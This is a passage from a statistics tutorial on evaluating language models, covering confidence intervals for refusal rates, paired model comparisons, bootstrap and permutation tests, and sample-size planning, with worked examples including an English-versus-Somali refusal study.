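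An evaluator who only wants to know how high the rate could be can put the whole 5 percent error on the upper limit. If none of n samples shows the behaviour, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. After no refusals in 100 prompts, the rate is below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, and showing that it is below 1 percent takes 300 prompts without a refusal. The limit is about 4.7/n after one event and 6.3/n after two. The rule of three is slightly too cautious for small samples. For the 15 self-harm requests in Larsen's collection, it gives an upper limit of 20 percent, while the exact one-sided limit is 18 percent.

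The Beta posterior also has a problem when the count is 0. Cutting 2.5 percent off its lower end gives a lower limit of 0.03 percent, which excludes a rate of exactly 0 even though the data cannot rule it out. Brown and colleagues set the lower limit to 0 in this case. They also found that the Jeffreys upper limit is too low when the count is 0 (about 2.5 percent for n = 100) and replaced it with the Clopper-Pearson limit.

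*Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) reports how often chat models claim protective abilities that they lack, with 100 independent sessions per condition. Because every condition has the same n, the Wilson interval depends only on the number of sessions with such a claim, and one table of intervals covers the whole study. If no session in a condition contains one, the interval's upper limit is 3.7 percent.

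### The intervals in simulation

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data like those from language model evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in total. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80 to 99.5 percent and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times.

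The textbook interval contained the true rate less often than its stated coverage at every sample size. With 100 items, the 95 percent interval contained it 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the observed data many times, also fell short, even with 10,000 redraws. Both intervals were wider than they needed to be for the coverage they achieved. The Wilson interval and the Beta posterior came close to the stated coverage at all four sample sizes, and the Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide.

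Much of the shortfall comes from counts of 0 and n, where the textbook interval has zero width. When true rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, every count from 0 to n is equally likely, so these two counts make up 2/(n + 1) of datasets. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 50 percent with 3 items, 82 percent with 10, or 94 percent with 30. With 100 items, the two counts lower coverage by nearly two points, which is most of the observed gap. The bootstrap has the same ceiling, because resampling identical labels always gives identical labels.

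The result for the Beta posterior is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior. When the two match, Bayes' rule implies that a 95 percent credible interval contains the true rate in exactly 95 percent of datasets on average, whatever the sample size. The simulation was therefore almost bound to give this result, whereas Wilson's interval has no such guarantee.

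Bowyer and colleagues therefore tested the effect of a wrong prior by drawing the true rates from narrower distributions centred on 50, 83 and 17 percent while still analysing the data with a uniform prior. The credible intervals became too wide, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew. The distribution centred on 17 percent is the relevant one for models A and B, whose observed rates are 12 and 20 percent. Bowyer and colleagues also fixed the true rate at 50, 80 or 95 percent and got similar results. Coverage of the credible intervals generally stayed at least as good as that of the textbook method. By symmetry, a success rate of 95 percent corresponds to a refusal rate of 5 percent, so none of the fixed rates tests behaviours rarer than that, which safety evaluations often look for.

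Other comparisons also find that the textbook interval covers the true rate too rarely, but they differ slightly on what should replace it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the textbook interval's coverage is consistently below 95 percent. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95 percent, but fell as low as 89 percent with 11 samples and a rate of 95 percent. The paper favours the Agresti-Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5 percent. Arawjo scored intervals on a measure that rewards narrow intervals and penalises those that miss the true value. The Jeffreys and Wilson intervals did best on yes-or-no data, and Wilson is the default in the accompanying software.

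Very small samples remain difficult for every method. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for agents that control a computer, and describes their coverage as near the stated level with as few as three runs. This is true on average, but not at every success rate. With three runs and a true success rate of 6 percent, the interval excludes the true rate whenever the agent succeeds at least once, so its coverage is 83 percent. If an agent succeeds in all three runs, the Wilson interval is 44 to 100 percent and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 29 to 100 percent.

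### Clustered answers

None of the four intervals allows for clustered labels. Bowyer and colleagues simulated such labels by giving each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate θ:

cluster rate ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The number d controls how similar the clusters are. The correlation between two answers in the same cluster is 1/(d + 1). In the simulations d varied around an average of 1, and this correlation averaged about 0.6. Miller's figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 for the reading test DROP but only 0.1 for RACE-H, so the simulated clustering was strong but not unrealistic.

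With small samples, the textbook interval had the wrong coverage whether or not it used the clustered standard error. That correction needs a fair number of clusters to estimate their spread, and it also gives zero width when every label is the same. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson failed too. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. It works as follows:

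1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors.
2. Weight each pair by the probability that it would produce the observed number of successes in every cluster.
3. Redraw pairs in proportion to their weights, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of θ as the interval.

The model's coverage stayed nearly ideal when the true values of θ came from a distribution other than its prior. But the tests with fixed θ still drew d from the model's assumed distribution, so they do not show how well it works when clusters are much more or much less alike than it assumes.

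A rougher method is to put the effective number of answers into Wilson's formula. Suppose model A's 12 refusals in 100 answers came from 20 prompts with five answers each, and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5. The design effect is then 3, so the 100 answers give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens from 7.0–19.8 percent to 4.8–27.1 percent. The interval's accuracy depends on the estimated correlation, which is uncertain with 20 prompts.

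### When the textbook interval is good enough

Miller justifies the textbook interval with the central limit theorem (CLT). Under this theorem, the average score over a large number of questions approximately follows a bell curve if the scores are independent and have finite variance, whatever the shape of their distribution. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, and he advises that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions.

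Both sides accept the textbook method for large samples, and Bowyer and colleagues consider it appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. They object to using it on the many smaller benchmarks and on small categories within large ones. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, for example, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the method becomes safe, because it depends on the context and is hard to determine in advance.

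The textbook formula and Wilson's often give similar intervals. For a model that solves 137 of HumanEval's 164 problems, the 95 percent interval is 77.9 to 89.2 percent from the textbook formula and 77.1 to 88.4 percent from Wilson's, a difference of less than a point that would change few decisions. With 120 refusals in 1,000 prompts, the limits differ by at most 0.2 points. But if the true refusal rate is 0.1 percent, 37 percent of studies with 1,000 prompts will see no refusals, and the textbook formula will then give an interval of zero width. The formula's reliability depends more on the number of refusals than on the number of prompts, and developers now aim for and report low refusal rates.

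Since Wilson's interval takes no more data and a single line of code, there is little reason to ask whether a sample is large enough for the textbook one. A workable rule is:

- For one rate with independent labels, use Wilson at any sample size.
- If the interval has to support a safety claim, or the count is zero or close to it, use Clopper-Pearson, whose coverage cannot fall below the stated level. For a quick upper limit after no events, use 3/n.
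- If there is real prior information, or the reader needs a probability that the rate lies in a certain range, use the Beta posterior and state the prior. With very few samples, show the interval under a second prior as well.
- If the labels are clustered, use the clustered standard error when there are many clusters and the rate is not extreme. With few clusters, fit a model that includes them.

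## Estimating the difference between two models

Model A refused 12 of the 100 safe prompts and model B refused 20. Both models answered every prompt, so the prompts fall into four groups:

| | B refuses | B answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| A answers | 10 | 78 | 88 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The estimated gap is 8 points whether the evaluator uses the table's four counts or only its totals, but the uncertainty around that gap depends on the four counts.

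### Two intervals for the same gap

An evaluator who has only the two totals must treat them as independent samples. The variances of the two rates then add:

SE(unpaired) = √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) = 5.2 points

The 95 percent interval is 8 ± 10.1, or −2.1 to 18.1 points. It includes zero, so these totals alone are compatible with two equally cautious models.

A paired comparison works prompt by prompt. Give a prompt +1 if only B refuses it, −1 if only A refuses it, and 0 if the models do the same thing. The 100 scores are ten +1s, two −1s and 88 zeros. Their average is 0.08 and the average of their squares is 0.12, so their variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136:

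SE(paired) = √(0.1136/100) = 3.4 points

The interval shrinks to 8 ± 6.6 points, or 1.4 to 14.6, and no longer includes zero. Reaching the same precision with two separate sets of prompts would take 234 prompts in each set. Both intervals use the bell-curve approximation, and Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals contain the true difference too rarely in small samples.

### Why shared prompts help

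Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two models' per-prompt probabilities for prompt i. The variance of the difference between two labels is

Var(B's label) + Var(A's label) − 2 × Cov(A's label, B's label)

For a given prompt, the two models' answers are independent, so their covariance comes entirely from the prompts and equals the covariance of aᵢ and bᵢ. If the sample contains many alarming-sounding prompts, both refusal rates rise, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part of the rise. In the example, the models both refuse the same 10 percent of prompts. If their refusals were unrelated, this overlap would be 0.12 × 0.20, or 2.4 percent. The covariance is the difference between the two proportions, 0.076, and 0.1056 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.076 gives the 0.1136 above.

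If the two variances are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the labels, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller reports a reduction of one third in an example with that correlation, but this is an arithmetic error, since 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 is 1/12, not 1/9.

Correlations near 0.5 seem normal. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. The variance of the paired difference was usually close to the variance of a single model's score, which is about half the variance of an unpaired difference. Models A and B fit this pattern, since the variance of their paired difference is 0.11 and their individual variances are 0.11 and 0.16.

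Pairing has three requirements. Both models must receive the same prompts, the evaluator must keep the label for each prompt, and the models must tend to refuse the same ones. Published totals fail the second requirement. The third can fail too, and the totals of 12 and 20 do not reveal whether it does:

| Prompts both refuse | Only B refuses | Only A refuses | Paired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
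| 12 | 8 | 0 | 8 ± 5.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 ± 6.6 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 8 ± 9.1 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 8 ± 10.3 |
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 ± 11.0 |

Pairing does not narrow the interval if every prompt is equally likely to trigger a refusal, or if one model's refusals are unrelated to the other's. If model A refuses mainly medical questions and model B mainly legal ones, the correlation is negative and the paired interval is wider than the unpaired one. The paired interval is still correct, because the unpaired formula understates the variance of the difference. Pairing also does not correct for a judge that makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's.

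### Repeats count for more in a comparison

With K answers per prompt from each model, the variance of the estimated gap is

[Var(aᵢ − bᵢ) + (W_A + W_B)/K] / n

where W_A and W_B are the within-prompt variances. Pairing shrinks the between-prompt term and leaves the within-prompt terms alone, so random variation between answers makes up a larger share of what remains. Repeated answers, which add little to the estimate of one model's rate, can therefore help a good deal in a comparison of similar models.

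Wang found that the within-prompt part of the paired variance was typically larger than the between-prompt part. On HumanEval's 164 coding questions, two models that each solve about half need to be 11 points apart for an unpaired comparison to separate them. Either pairing or averaging many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis did not detect a difference. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each run over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

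The gain from repeated runs depends on how similar the two conditions are. Engineers at the job site Indeed asked five small models questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with and without an instruction to think step by step, five times each. On mathematics, the instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 42.3 points. It helped on the same questions every time, so using five runs instead of one narrowed the interval by only about 3 percent. Qwen 3 8B's accuracy fell by 1.0 point (95 percent interval 0.4 to 1.6). Nearly all the variation in that difference came from reruns, so five runs cut the interval's width by more than half.

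### Difference, ratio or odds ratio

The same four counts support several measures of how far apart the models are. The difference is 20 − 12 = 8 points. The ratio is 20/12 = 1.67, so B refuses 67 percent more often. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio is (20/80)/(12/88) = 1.83. These measures can diverge sharply:

| Rates of A and B | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
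|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 20% | 8 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| 1% and 9% | 8 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.3% and 0.5% | 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 80% and 88% | 8 | 1.10 | 1.83 |
| 0% and 8% | 8 | undefined | undefined |

When both rates are near zero, the odds ratio almost equals the ratio of the rates, because nearly all answers lack the behaviour. A difference of 0.2 percentage points can look negligible even though it means 2,000 extra refusals in a million safe requests. A ratio can make a small change look large, since a rise from one refusal in a million to two is a doubling. Reporting both rates along with one measure of the gap avoids both mistakes.

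The ratio also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. Model B refuses 1.67 times as often as A, while A answers only 1.10 times as often as B. The odds ratio is 1.83 either way, which is one reason regression models use it, but few readers are used to thinking in odds, and many will misread 1.83 as "83 percent more often".

Paired data give another odds ratio. Conditional logistic regression, which compares the two models within each prompt, estimates it as the number of prompts that only B refuses divided by the number that only A refuses, 10/2 = 5. This ratio describes how much higher B's odds of refusing are on a given prompt, assuming the factor is the same for every prompt, whereas 1.83 compares the odds across all prompts together. Both numbers are correct, so a paper that reports "the odds ratio" should state which one it means. An ordinary logistic regression with a separate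 term for each prompt overestimates the within-prompt ratio as 5² = 25, because there are only two answers per prompt.

Ratios are very uncertain when events are rare. For models A and B, the paired 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 1.08 to 2.58. If the models had refused 3 and 5 of 1,000 prompts, the ratio would still be 1.67, but its unpaired interval would run from about 0.4 to 7. A paired interval can't be calculated from these totals because they don't show how many prompts both models refused.

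### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap treats the observed prompts as a stand-in for the population and measures how much the result changes when the evaluator draws from them again:

1. Make a table with one row per prompt, holding model A's and model B's labels for that prompt, including all repeats.
2. Draw 100 rows at random with replacement. Some prompts will appear twice or more and others not at all.
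3. Compute the gap between the two models on the redrawn rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, sort the gaps, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

For the running example, this gives about 2 to 15 points, close to the formula's 1.4 to 14.6. The redrawn gaps are whole numbers of points because there are 100 prompts.

The method works for almost any measure, since only step 3 changes. Miller's view that evaluators seldom need it is fair for a plain difference in rates. Indeed's simulations of a single model's accuracy support this: with 200 inputs and five runs each, the bell-curve formula and the bootstrap gave intervals with nearly equal width (5.94 and 5.92 points) and coverage (94.7 and 95.2 percent). The bootstrap is more useful for measures whose intervals have complicated formulas or none, such as a ratio of two rates, but it still needs enough events.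 If model A had refused only 2 of 100 prompts, about 13 percent of the resamples would contain no refusals by A, leaving the ratio undefined.

In step 2, both models' answers to a prompt have to stay together. Redrawing A's answers and B's answers separately breaks the pairing and brings back the wider interval. Redrawing individual answers when there are several per prompt makes the interval too narrow. For example, if each model's five answers to a prompt always had the same label, a bootstrap that redraws 500 separate pairs of answers would give 8 ± 3.0 points instead of 8 ± 6.6.

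Researchers who study model behaviour have adopted this rule. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) resamples questions, keeping all conditions of each question together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) resamples whole clusters, never single rows. For some rates, the study had kept only the total over 670 answers and could not do this, so it computed a Wilson interval with the 52 prompts as the sample size. This is cautious but far better than using 670.

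### Which bootstrap for repeated answers

With several answers per prompt, there are several ways to redraw them, and Indeed's engineers measured how well each one works. They simulated a model with a true accuracy of 70 percent, created 2,000 datasets for each setting and computed a 95 percent interval for each dataset from 5,000 resamples. With 200 inputs, the results were:

| What each resample contains | Answers per input | Coverage | Width (points) |
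|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn inputs, one answer collected for each | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Redrawn inputs with all their answers (cluster bootstrap) | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Redrawn inputs, then redrawn answers within each (hierarchical bootstrap) | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Redrawn inputs, one random answer from each | 5 | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Redrawn inputs, with the majority label of each | 5 | 0.0% | 8.9 |

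The cluster bootstrap gave the narrowest interval and the right coverage. Picking one random answer per redrawn input gives an interval as wide as that of a one-answer study, which is wider than necessary because the estimate uses five answers per input. Using majority labels biases the estimate, so the interval misses the true accuracy.

The hierarchical bootstrap gives intervals that are too wide because it counts the variation between answers to the same input twice. The average label of a redrawn input already includes the random variation in its five answers, and redrawing those answers adds it again. The excess width is greater when answers to the same input are less correlated. In Indeed's simulation that correlation was only 0.025, far lower than in most refusal data, so nearly all the variation was between answers to the same input, and the hierarchical interval was 31 percent wider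 than the cluster interval.

The hierarchical and cluster bootstraps barely differ when the correlation is more typical. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, simulated 99 coding problems with five runs each, with correlations (0.59 to 0.96) matched to those of real models. Intervals from the hierarchical bootstrap covered the true rate in 94.9 to 95.6 percent of datasets, and those from the cluster bootstrap in 93.5 to 94.8 percent. Intervals that treated all 495 runs as independent covered it in only 60 to 72 percent.

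With few clusters, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contain the true value less often than they should. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* simulated texts written by between 5 and 50 people, with about 30 texts per person. The cluster bootstrap's coverage never reached 95 percent and was below 90 percent with fewer than 20 people. Adding one artificial person, with one success and one failure, raised coverage. With this addition and 20 people, the cluster bootstrap covered the true value 91.7 percent of the time and the hierarchical bootstrap 94.7 percent. The hierarchical bootstrap probably does well here because its double counting offsets the shortage of clusters, as Zhou and colleagues also suggest for their 99 problems.

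An evaluator with 100 or more prompts can therefore use the cluster bootstrap. With 20 or so, the hierarchical version is safer, though both can fail when the behaviour is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared models' answers to the same requests in different framings, using 20 items with 84 answers each. The bootstrap resampled items, keeping each item's answers together, and refitted a regression each time. For one effect on harmful compliance, the usual formula gave a p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18, because some resamples had almost no variation in harmful compliance, which made their standard errors unstable. The estimate kept its sign in 99.5 percent of resamples. The paper takes 0.025 as its main result, but the formula may also be unreliable with so few items and events, so the disagreement is a reason to collect more items.

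### Swapping the labels

The permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. If the two models are equally likely to refuse, it shouldn't matter which model gave which of the two labels for a prompt:

1. For each prompt, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two models' labels, and on tails, leave them.
2. Compute the gap between the models.
3. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the gap, in either direction, is at least as large as the observed 8 points.

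Swapping changes nothing on the 88 prompts where the models agree. The gap depends only on the 12 prompts where they disagree, which statisticians call discordant pairs. Each coin toss gives one of these refusals to A or to B, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely outcomes. The gap reaches 8 points when one model gets at most two of the 12 refusals. There is 1 way to get none, 12 ways to get one and 66 ways to get two, and either model can be the one with few:

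p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66)/4,096 = 0.039

This is the exact form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947, so it needs no random shuffling. An unpaired test on the totals gives a p-value of 0.12. The paired p-value would have been 0.008 if all of A's 12 refusals had been among B's 20, and 0.22 if none had been. *Answer First, Reason Later* prints the two discordant counts beside its results, so a reader can redo the test.

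The p-value should count shuffled differences that tie with the observed one as well as those that exceed it. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for large evaluations, describes the p-value as the share of shuffled differences that exceed the observed one. Taken literally, this leaves out the ties, and with numbers this small the example's p-value would fall from 0.039 to 0.006. If there are several answers per prompt, the evaluator should swap a prompt's whole sets of answers between the models. Shuffling individual answers tests whether the models behave identically on every prompt, which can be false even when their overall refusal rates are equal.

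The exact test is cautious. With five discordant pairs, its p-value cannot be lower than 0.06, even if all five differ in the same direction. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false positive rates of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At the 5 percent level, the exact test's rate averaged 2.0 percent, so it misses real differences that a less cautious test would find. The version based on the normal distribution, which divides the difference between the discordant counts by the square root of their sum, averaged 4.3 percent. Its rate exceeded 5 percent in 29 percent of scenarios, but was never above 5.4 percent.

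They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In the example, 0.039 − 0.016 gives 0.022. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5 percent in their scenarios, and it needed nearly as few pairs as the bell-curve version to detect a difference. They advise against the exact test and against the bell-curve version with a continuity correction, which is at least as cautious as the exact test.

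Software doesn't always follow this advice. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that takes a table of scores per item and returns the gap, an interval and a p-value in one call. It offers the permutation test, a bootstrap test, McNemar's test and a bootstrap that redraws clusters. Its McNemar's test is exact when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and uses the continuity correction otherwise. Evaluators can avoid the correction by choosing the permutation test.

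### How many resamples

Random resampling adds noise to the p-value. An estimate from R shuffles has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/R). In the example, where the exact p-value is 0.039, the standard error is 0.006 with 1,000 shuffles and 0.002 with 10,000. The estimate would exceed 0.05 in about 3 percent of runs with 1,000 shuffles, and almost never with 10,000. Bowyer and colleagues use 10,000 resamples throughout. Since resampling requires no model calls, there is little reason to use fewer.

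Borderline results can change with the random seed even with a few thousand resamples. Zhou and colleagues used 2,000 resamples to compare neighbouring models on a leaderboard and could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs. When they repeated the analysis with 50 different seeds, five of them gave 13 inseparable pairs.

Estimating very small p-values takes more shuffles. The smallest p-value evalci can report is 1/(R + 1), where R is the number of shuffles, so with 10,000 shuffles it cannot report a value below about 0.0001, however strong the result.

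More resamples make the calculation more exact but add no evidence. In the running example, the models disagree on 12 prompts. A million resamples would still draw on only those 12 disagreements, and the interval would still run from about 2 to 15 points. If two models gave identical labels on all 100 prompts, every resample would have a gap of zero, and both ends of the interval would be zero. An interval that contains zero doesn't show that the models are equal. *Answer First, Reason Later* reports one estimated effect of −1.2 points from 247 questions, with a 90 percent interval from −6.1 to +3.6. It treats any interval that crosses zero and extends beyond 3 points as inconclusive.

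### Subtracting posterior draws

A Bayesian analysis of the difference starts from the posterior distributions of the two rates. With uniform priors, model A's refusal rate follows Beta(13, 89) and model B's follows Beta(21, 81):

1. Draw a random rate for A and a random rate for B from these distributions.
2. Subtract A's from B's.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

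The 95 percent credible interval runs from about −2 to 18 points. B's rate is higher in about 94 percent of the draws, and this share is the probability that B refuses more often, given the data and the priors. If step 2 divides instead of subtracting, the same draws give an interval for the ratio or the odds ratio.

This version ignores the pairing. Bowyer and colleagues also describe a paired model in which the two labels for a prompt have an unknown correlation, with a uniform prior from −1 to 1. They fit it by drawing samples from the priors, weighting them and resampling, as they do for their model of clustered answers. They prefer the paired model because it works better when the priors are wrong.

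The four counts also allow a simpler paired analysis. It puts a uniform prior on the probabilities of the four outcomes (both refuse, only B, only A, neither), which amounts to adding one prompt to each group. It then repeatedly draws the four probabilities from the resulting Dirichlet distribution, a version of the Beta distribution for more than two outcomes, and subtracts the probability of "only A" from that of "only B" in each draw. The interval for the difference is about 1 to 15 percentage points, and the probability that B refuses more often is 98.9 percent.

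That figure includes differences of any size above zero. An evaluator who cares only about gaps of at least 5 points can instead calculate the share of draws that are 5 points or more. This estimates the probability of such a gap, which neither McNemar's test nor a confidence interval provides.

### Comparing many models

A leaderboard compares many models at once. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each. In every resample they drew one set of problems and used it for all 16 models, so the comparison between any two models was paired. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6 percent and GPT-4.1-mini 59.0, and GPT-4.1 came out ahead in 57 percent of the resamples, only slightly more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

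Each comparison also adds a chance of a false finding. At the 5 percent level, 36 comparisons between equally good models would produce about two false findings on average. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match.

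Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not significant after the correction, although by the usual formula each had a p-value below 0.03 on its own. Only total scores were public, so the test had to be unpaired. Because models tend to get the same questions wrong, a paired test would probably have found more of the gaps significant. The other five gaps each have an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, which is the smallest possible value, 36/10,001, and is consistent with a run of 10,000 shuffles.

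Results from small studies rarely remain significant after such a correction. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested how six models' verdicts on the same 30 legal cases changed after a swap in the input, and ran the exact McNemar test on every pair of models. The two comparisons that the paper relies on most both had p-values below 0.05, but only one remained significant after the Bonferroni correction. If the correction covers all 15 pairs, the exact test needs at least ten discordant cases to reach significance, and with only ten, all must be in the same direction.

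### A real case: refusals in English and Somali

The same methods apply to one model under two ways of prompting. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, sent 100 harmful requests to four small open models in English and in Somali, once each at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each answer as refused, complied or unclear. Each English prompt and its Somali translation form a pair. Dahir computed intervals for the gaps with a paired bootstrap of 10,000 resamples and tested the gaps with the exact McNemar test:

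| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Gap in points (95% interval) | Refused only in English / only in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 93 (88 to 98) | 93 / 0 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 78 (68 to 87) | 82 / 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 71 (61 to 80) | 73 / 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 40 (31 to 50) | 40 / 0 |

Every p-value is below 10⁻¹¹, so chance cannot explain the gaps.

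Llama and Gemma refused all 100 English prompts, so every resample had a 100 percent refusal rate and the bootstrap interval had no width. Dahir replaced it with the Wilson interval, 96 to 100 percent. The intervals for the two gaps still use an English rate of exactly 100 percent, so they include only the uncertainty in the Somali rate. An English rate of 96 percent would lower these gaps by 4 points, which matters little for gaps of 40 and 93 points but would matter for a gap of 5. The odds ratio is undefined for both models.

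Pairing didn't narrow any of the four intervals. It couldn't for Llama and Gemma, because they refused every English prompt, so their English answers didn't vary and couldn't correlate with their Somali answers. For Aya, the paired formula gives 78 ± 9.8 points and the unpaired formula gives 78 ± 8.5. Four of Aya's five Somali refusals were on prompts it had complied with in English, so the correlation was slightly negative. Its refusals in Somali may have little to do with how harmful the request is. In a separate check, Dahir found that Aya refused 34 percent of 50 harmless Somali prompts.

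The refusal gaps are large, but they don't measure differences in harmful help. Of the 100 Somali answers from each model, 91 of Aya's were labelled unclear, 81 of Llama's, 71 of Qwen's and 30 of Gemma's. Many of these were in the wrong language, incoherent or off topic. Counting compliance instead of refusals changes the result. Llama complied with 12 more prompts in Somali than in English, Gemma with 10 more and Aya with 13 fewer, while Qwen complied with 4 in each language. On the harmless prompts, only 6 percent of Llama's answers and none of Qwen's were on topic, so poor Somali explains part of the refusal gap.

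One person translated the prompts, labelled the 34 answers that the judge declined to classify, and checked a sample of the judge's labels. The bootstrap intervals estimate how much the gaps would vary with another 100 prompts of the same kind, translated and labelled in the same way, so they do not include the uncertainty from those steps.

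## How small a difference a small evaluation can detect

A hundred prompts were plenty to establish the gaps of 40 points or more between English and Somali refusal rates. They are too few to reliably detect the 8-point gap between models A and B, and close to useless for a 2-point gap. An evaluator can work this out before sending any prompts.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive occurs when a test finds a difference between models that behave alike, and a false negative occurs when it misses a real difference. The significance level, usually 5 percent, sets the false positive rate. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size, or one minus the false negative rate at that size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study will detect with a chosen power, by convention 80 percent.

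### The sample-size formula

Let δ be the true gap, V the variance of the difference for one prompt, and n the number of prompts. The estimated gap then has a standard error of √(V/n).

1. To be significant at the 5 percent level, the estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
2. Estimates follow a bell curve around δ, and 80 percent of them lie above δ − 0.84 standard errors.
3. Power is therefore 80 percent when δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, which means δ = 2.80 SE.
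4. Putting √(V/n) in place of SE and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

If models A and B truly refuse 12 and 20 percent of safe prompts and each answers its own set, V is 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.2656, and n is 326 prompts per model. If they share the prompts and disagree on 12 percent of them, V is 0.1136 as before (the disagreement rate minus the squared gap), and 140 prompts are enough. These are the numbers of prompts for other gaps, with model A at 12 percent:

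| True gap (points) | Separate prompts, per model | Shared prompts, 12% disagreement | Shared prompts, 5% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 326 | 140 | impossible |
| 4 | 1,178 | 581 | 238 |
| 2 | 4,435 | 2,347 | 974 |
| 1 | 17,166 | 9,411 | 3,917 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. Models that differ by 8 points must disagree on at least 8 percent of prompts, which is why one cell is empty. Raising the power to 90 percent takes about a third more prompts in every cell.

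The formula also gives the minimum detectable effect for a fixed number of prompts. With 100 shared prompts and 12 percent disagreement, this effect is 9.4 points, and with separate prompts it is 15.5. The power to detect the 8-point gap is 66 percent with shared prompts and 34 percent with separate ones.

Those figures assume the bell-curve test. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends simulation, which works for any test. The evaluator picks a gap and a disagreement rate, generates many artificial datasets to match, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the result is significant in the right direction. For models A and B on 100 shared prompts, the exact McNemar test detects the gap only about 56 percent of the time.

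The disagreement rate can be estimated from validation data or from a small pilot on similar prompts. Card and colleagues found that on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, two models' agreement on the validation questions predicted their agreement on the test questions almost perfectly. Software may ignore the disagreement rate by default. For example, the power function in Chandrahas's library uses the formula for separate samples unless the user asks for a simulation with shared difficulty.

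Without pairing or large samples, the smallest detectable gap can be very large. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which studied whether narratives sway models' approval decisions, had 20 answers per condition. With that many answers, the smallest detectable gap is a little over 40 points. For all 14,618 answers together, the paper gives the smallest detectable gap as 2.2 points in one place and 1.6 in another. The formula yields 1.6 if each condition had 14,618 answers and 2.2 if that was the total for both.

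### Adding repeated answers

With K_A answers per prompt from model A and K_B from model B, Miller's version of the formula is

n = 7.85 × (Var(aᵢ − bᵢ) + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B) / δ²

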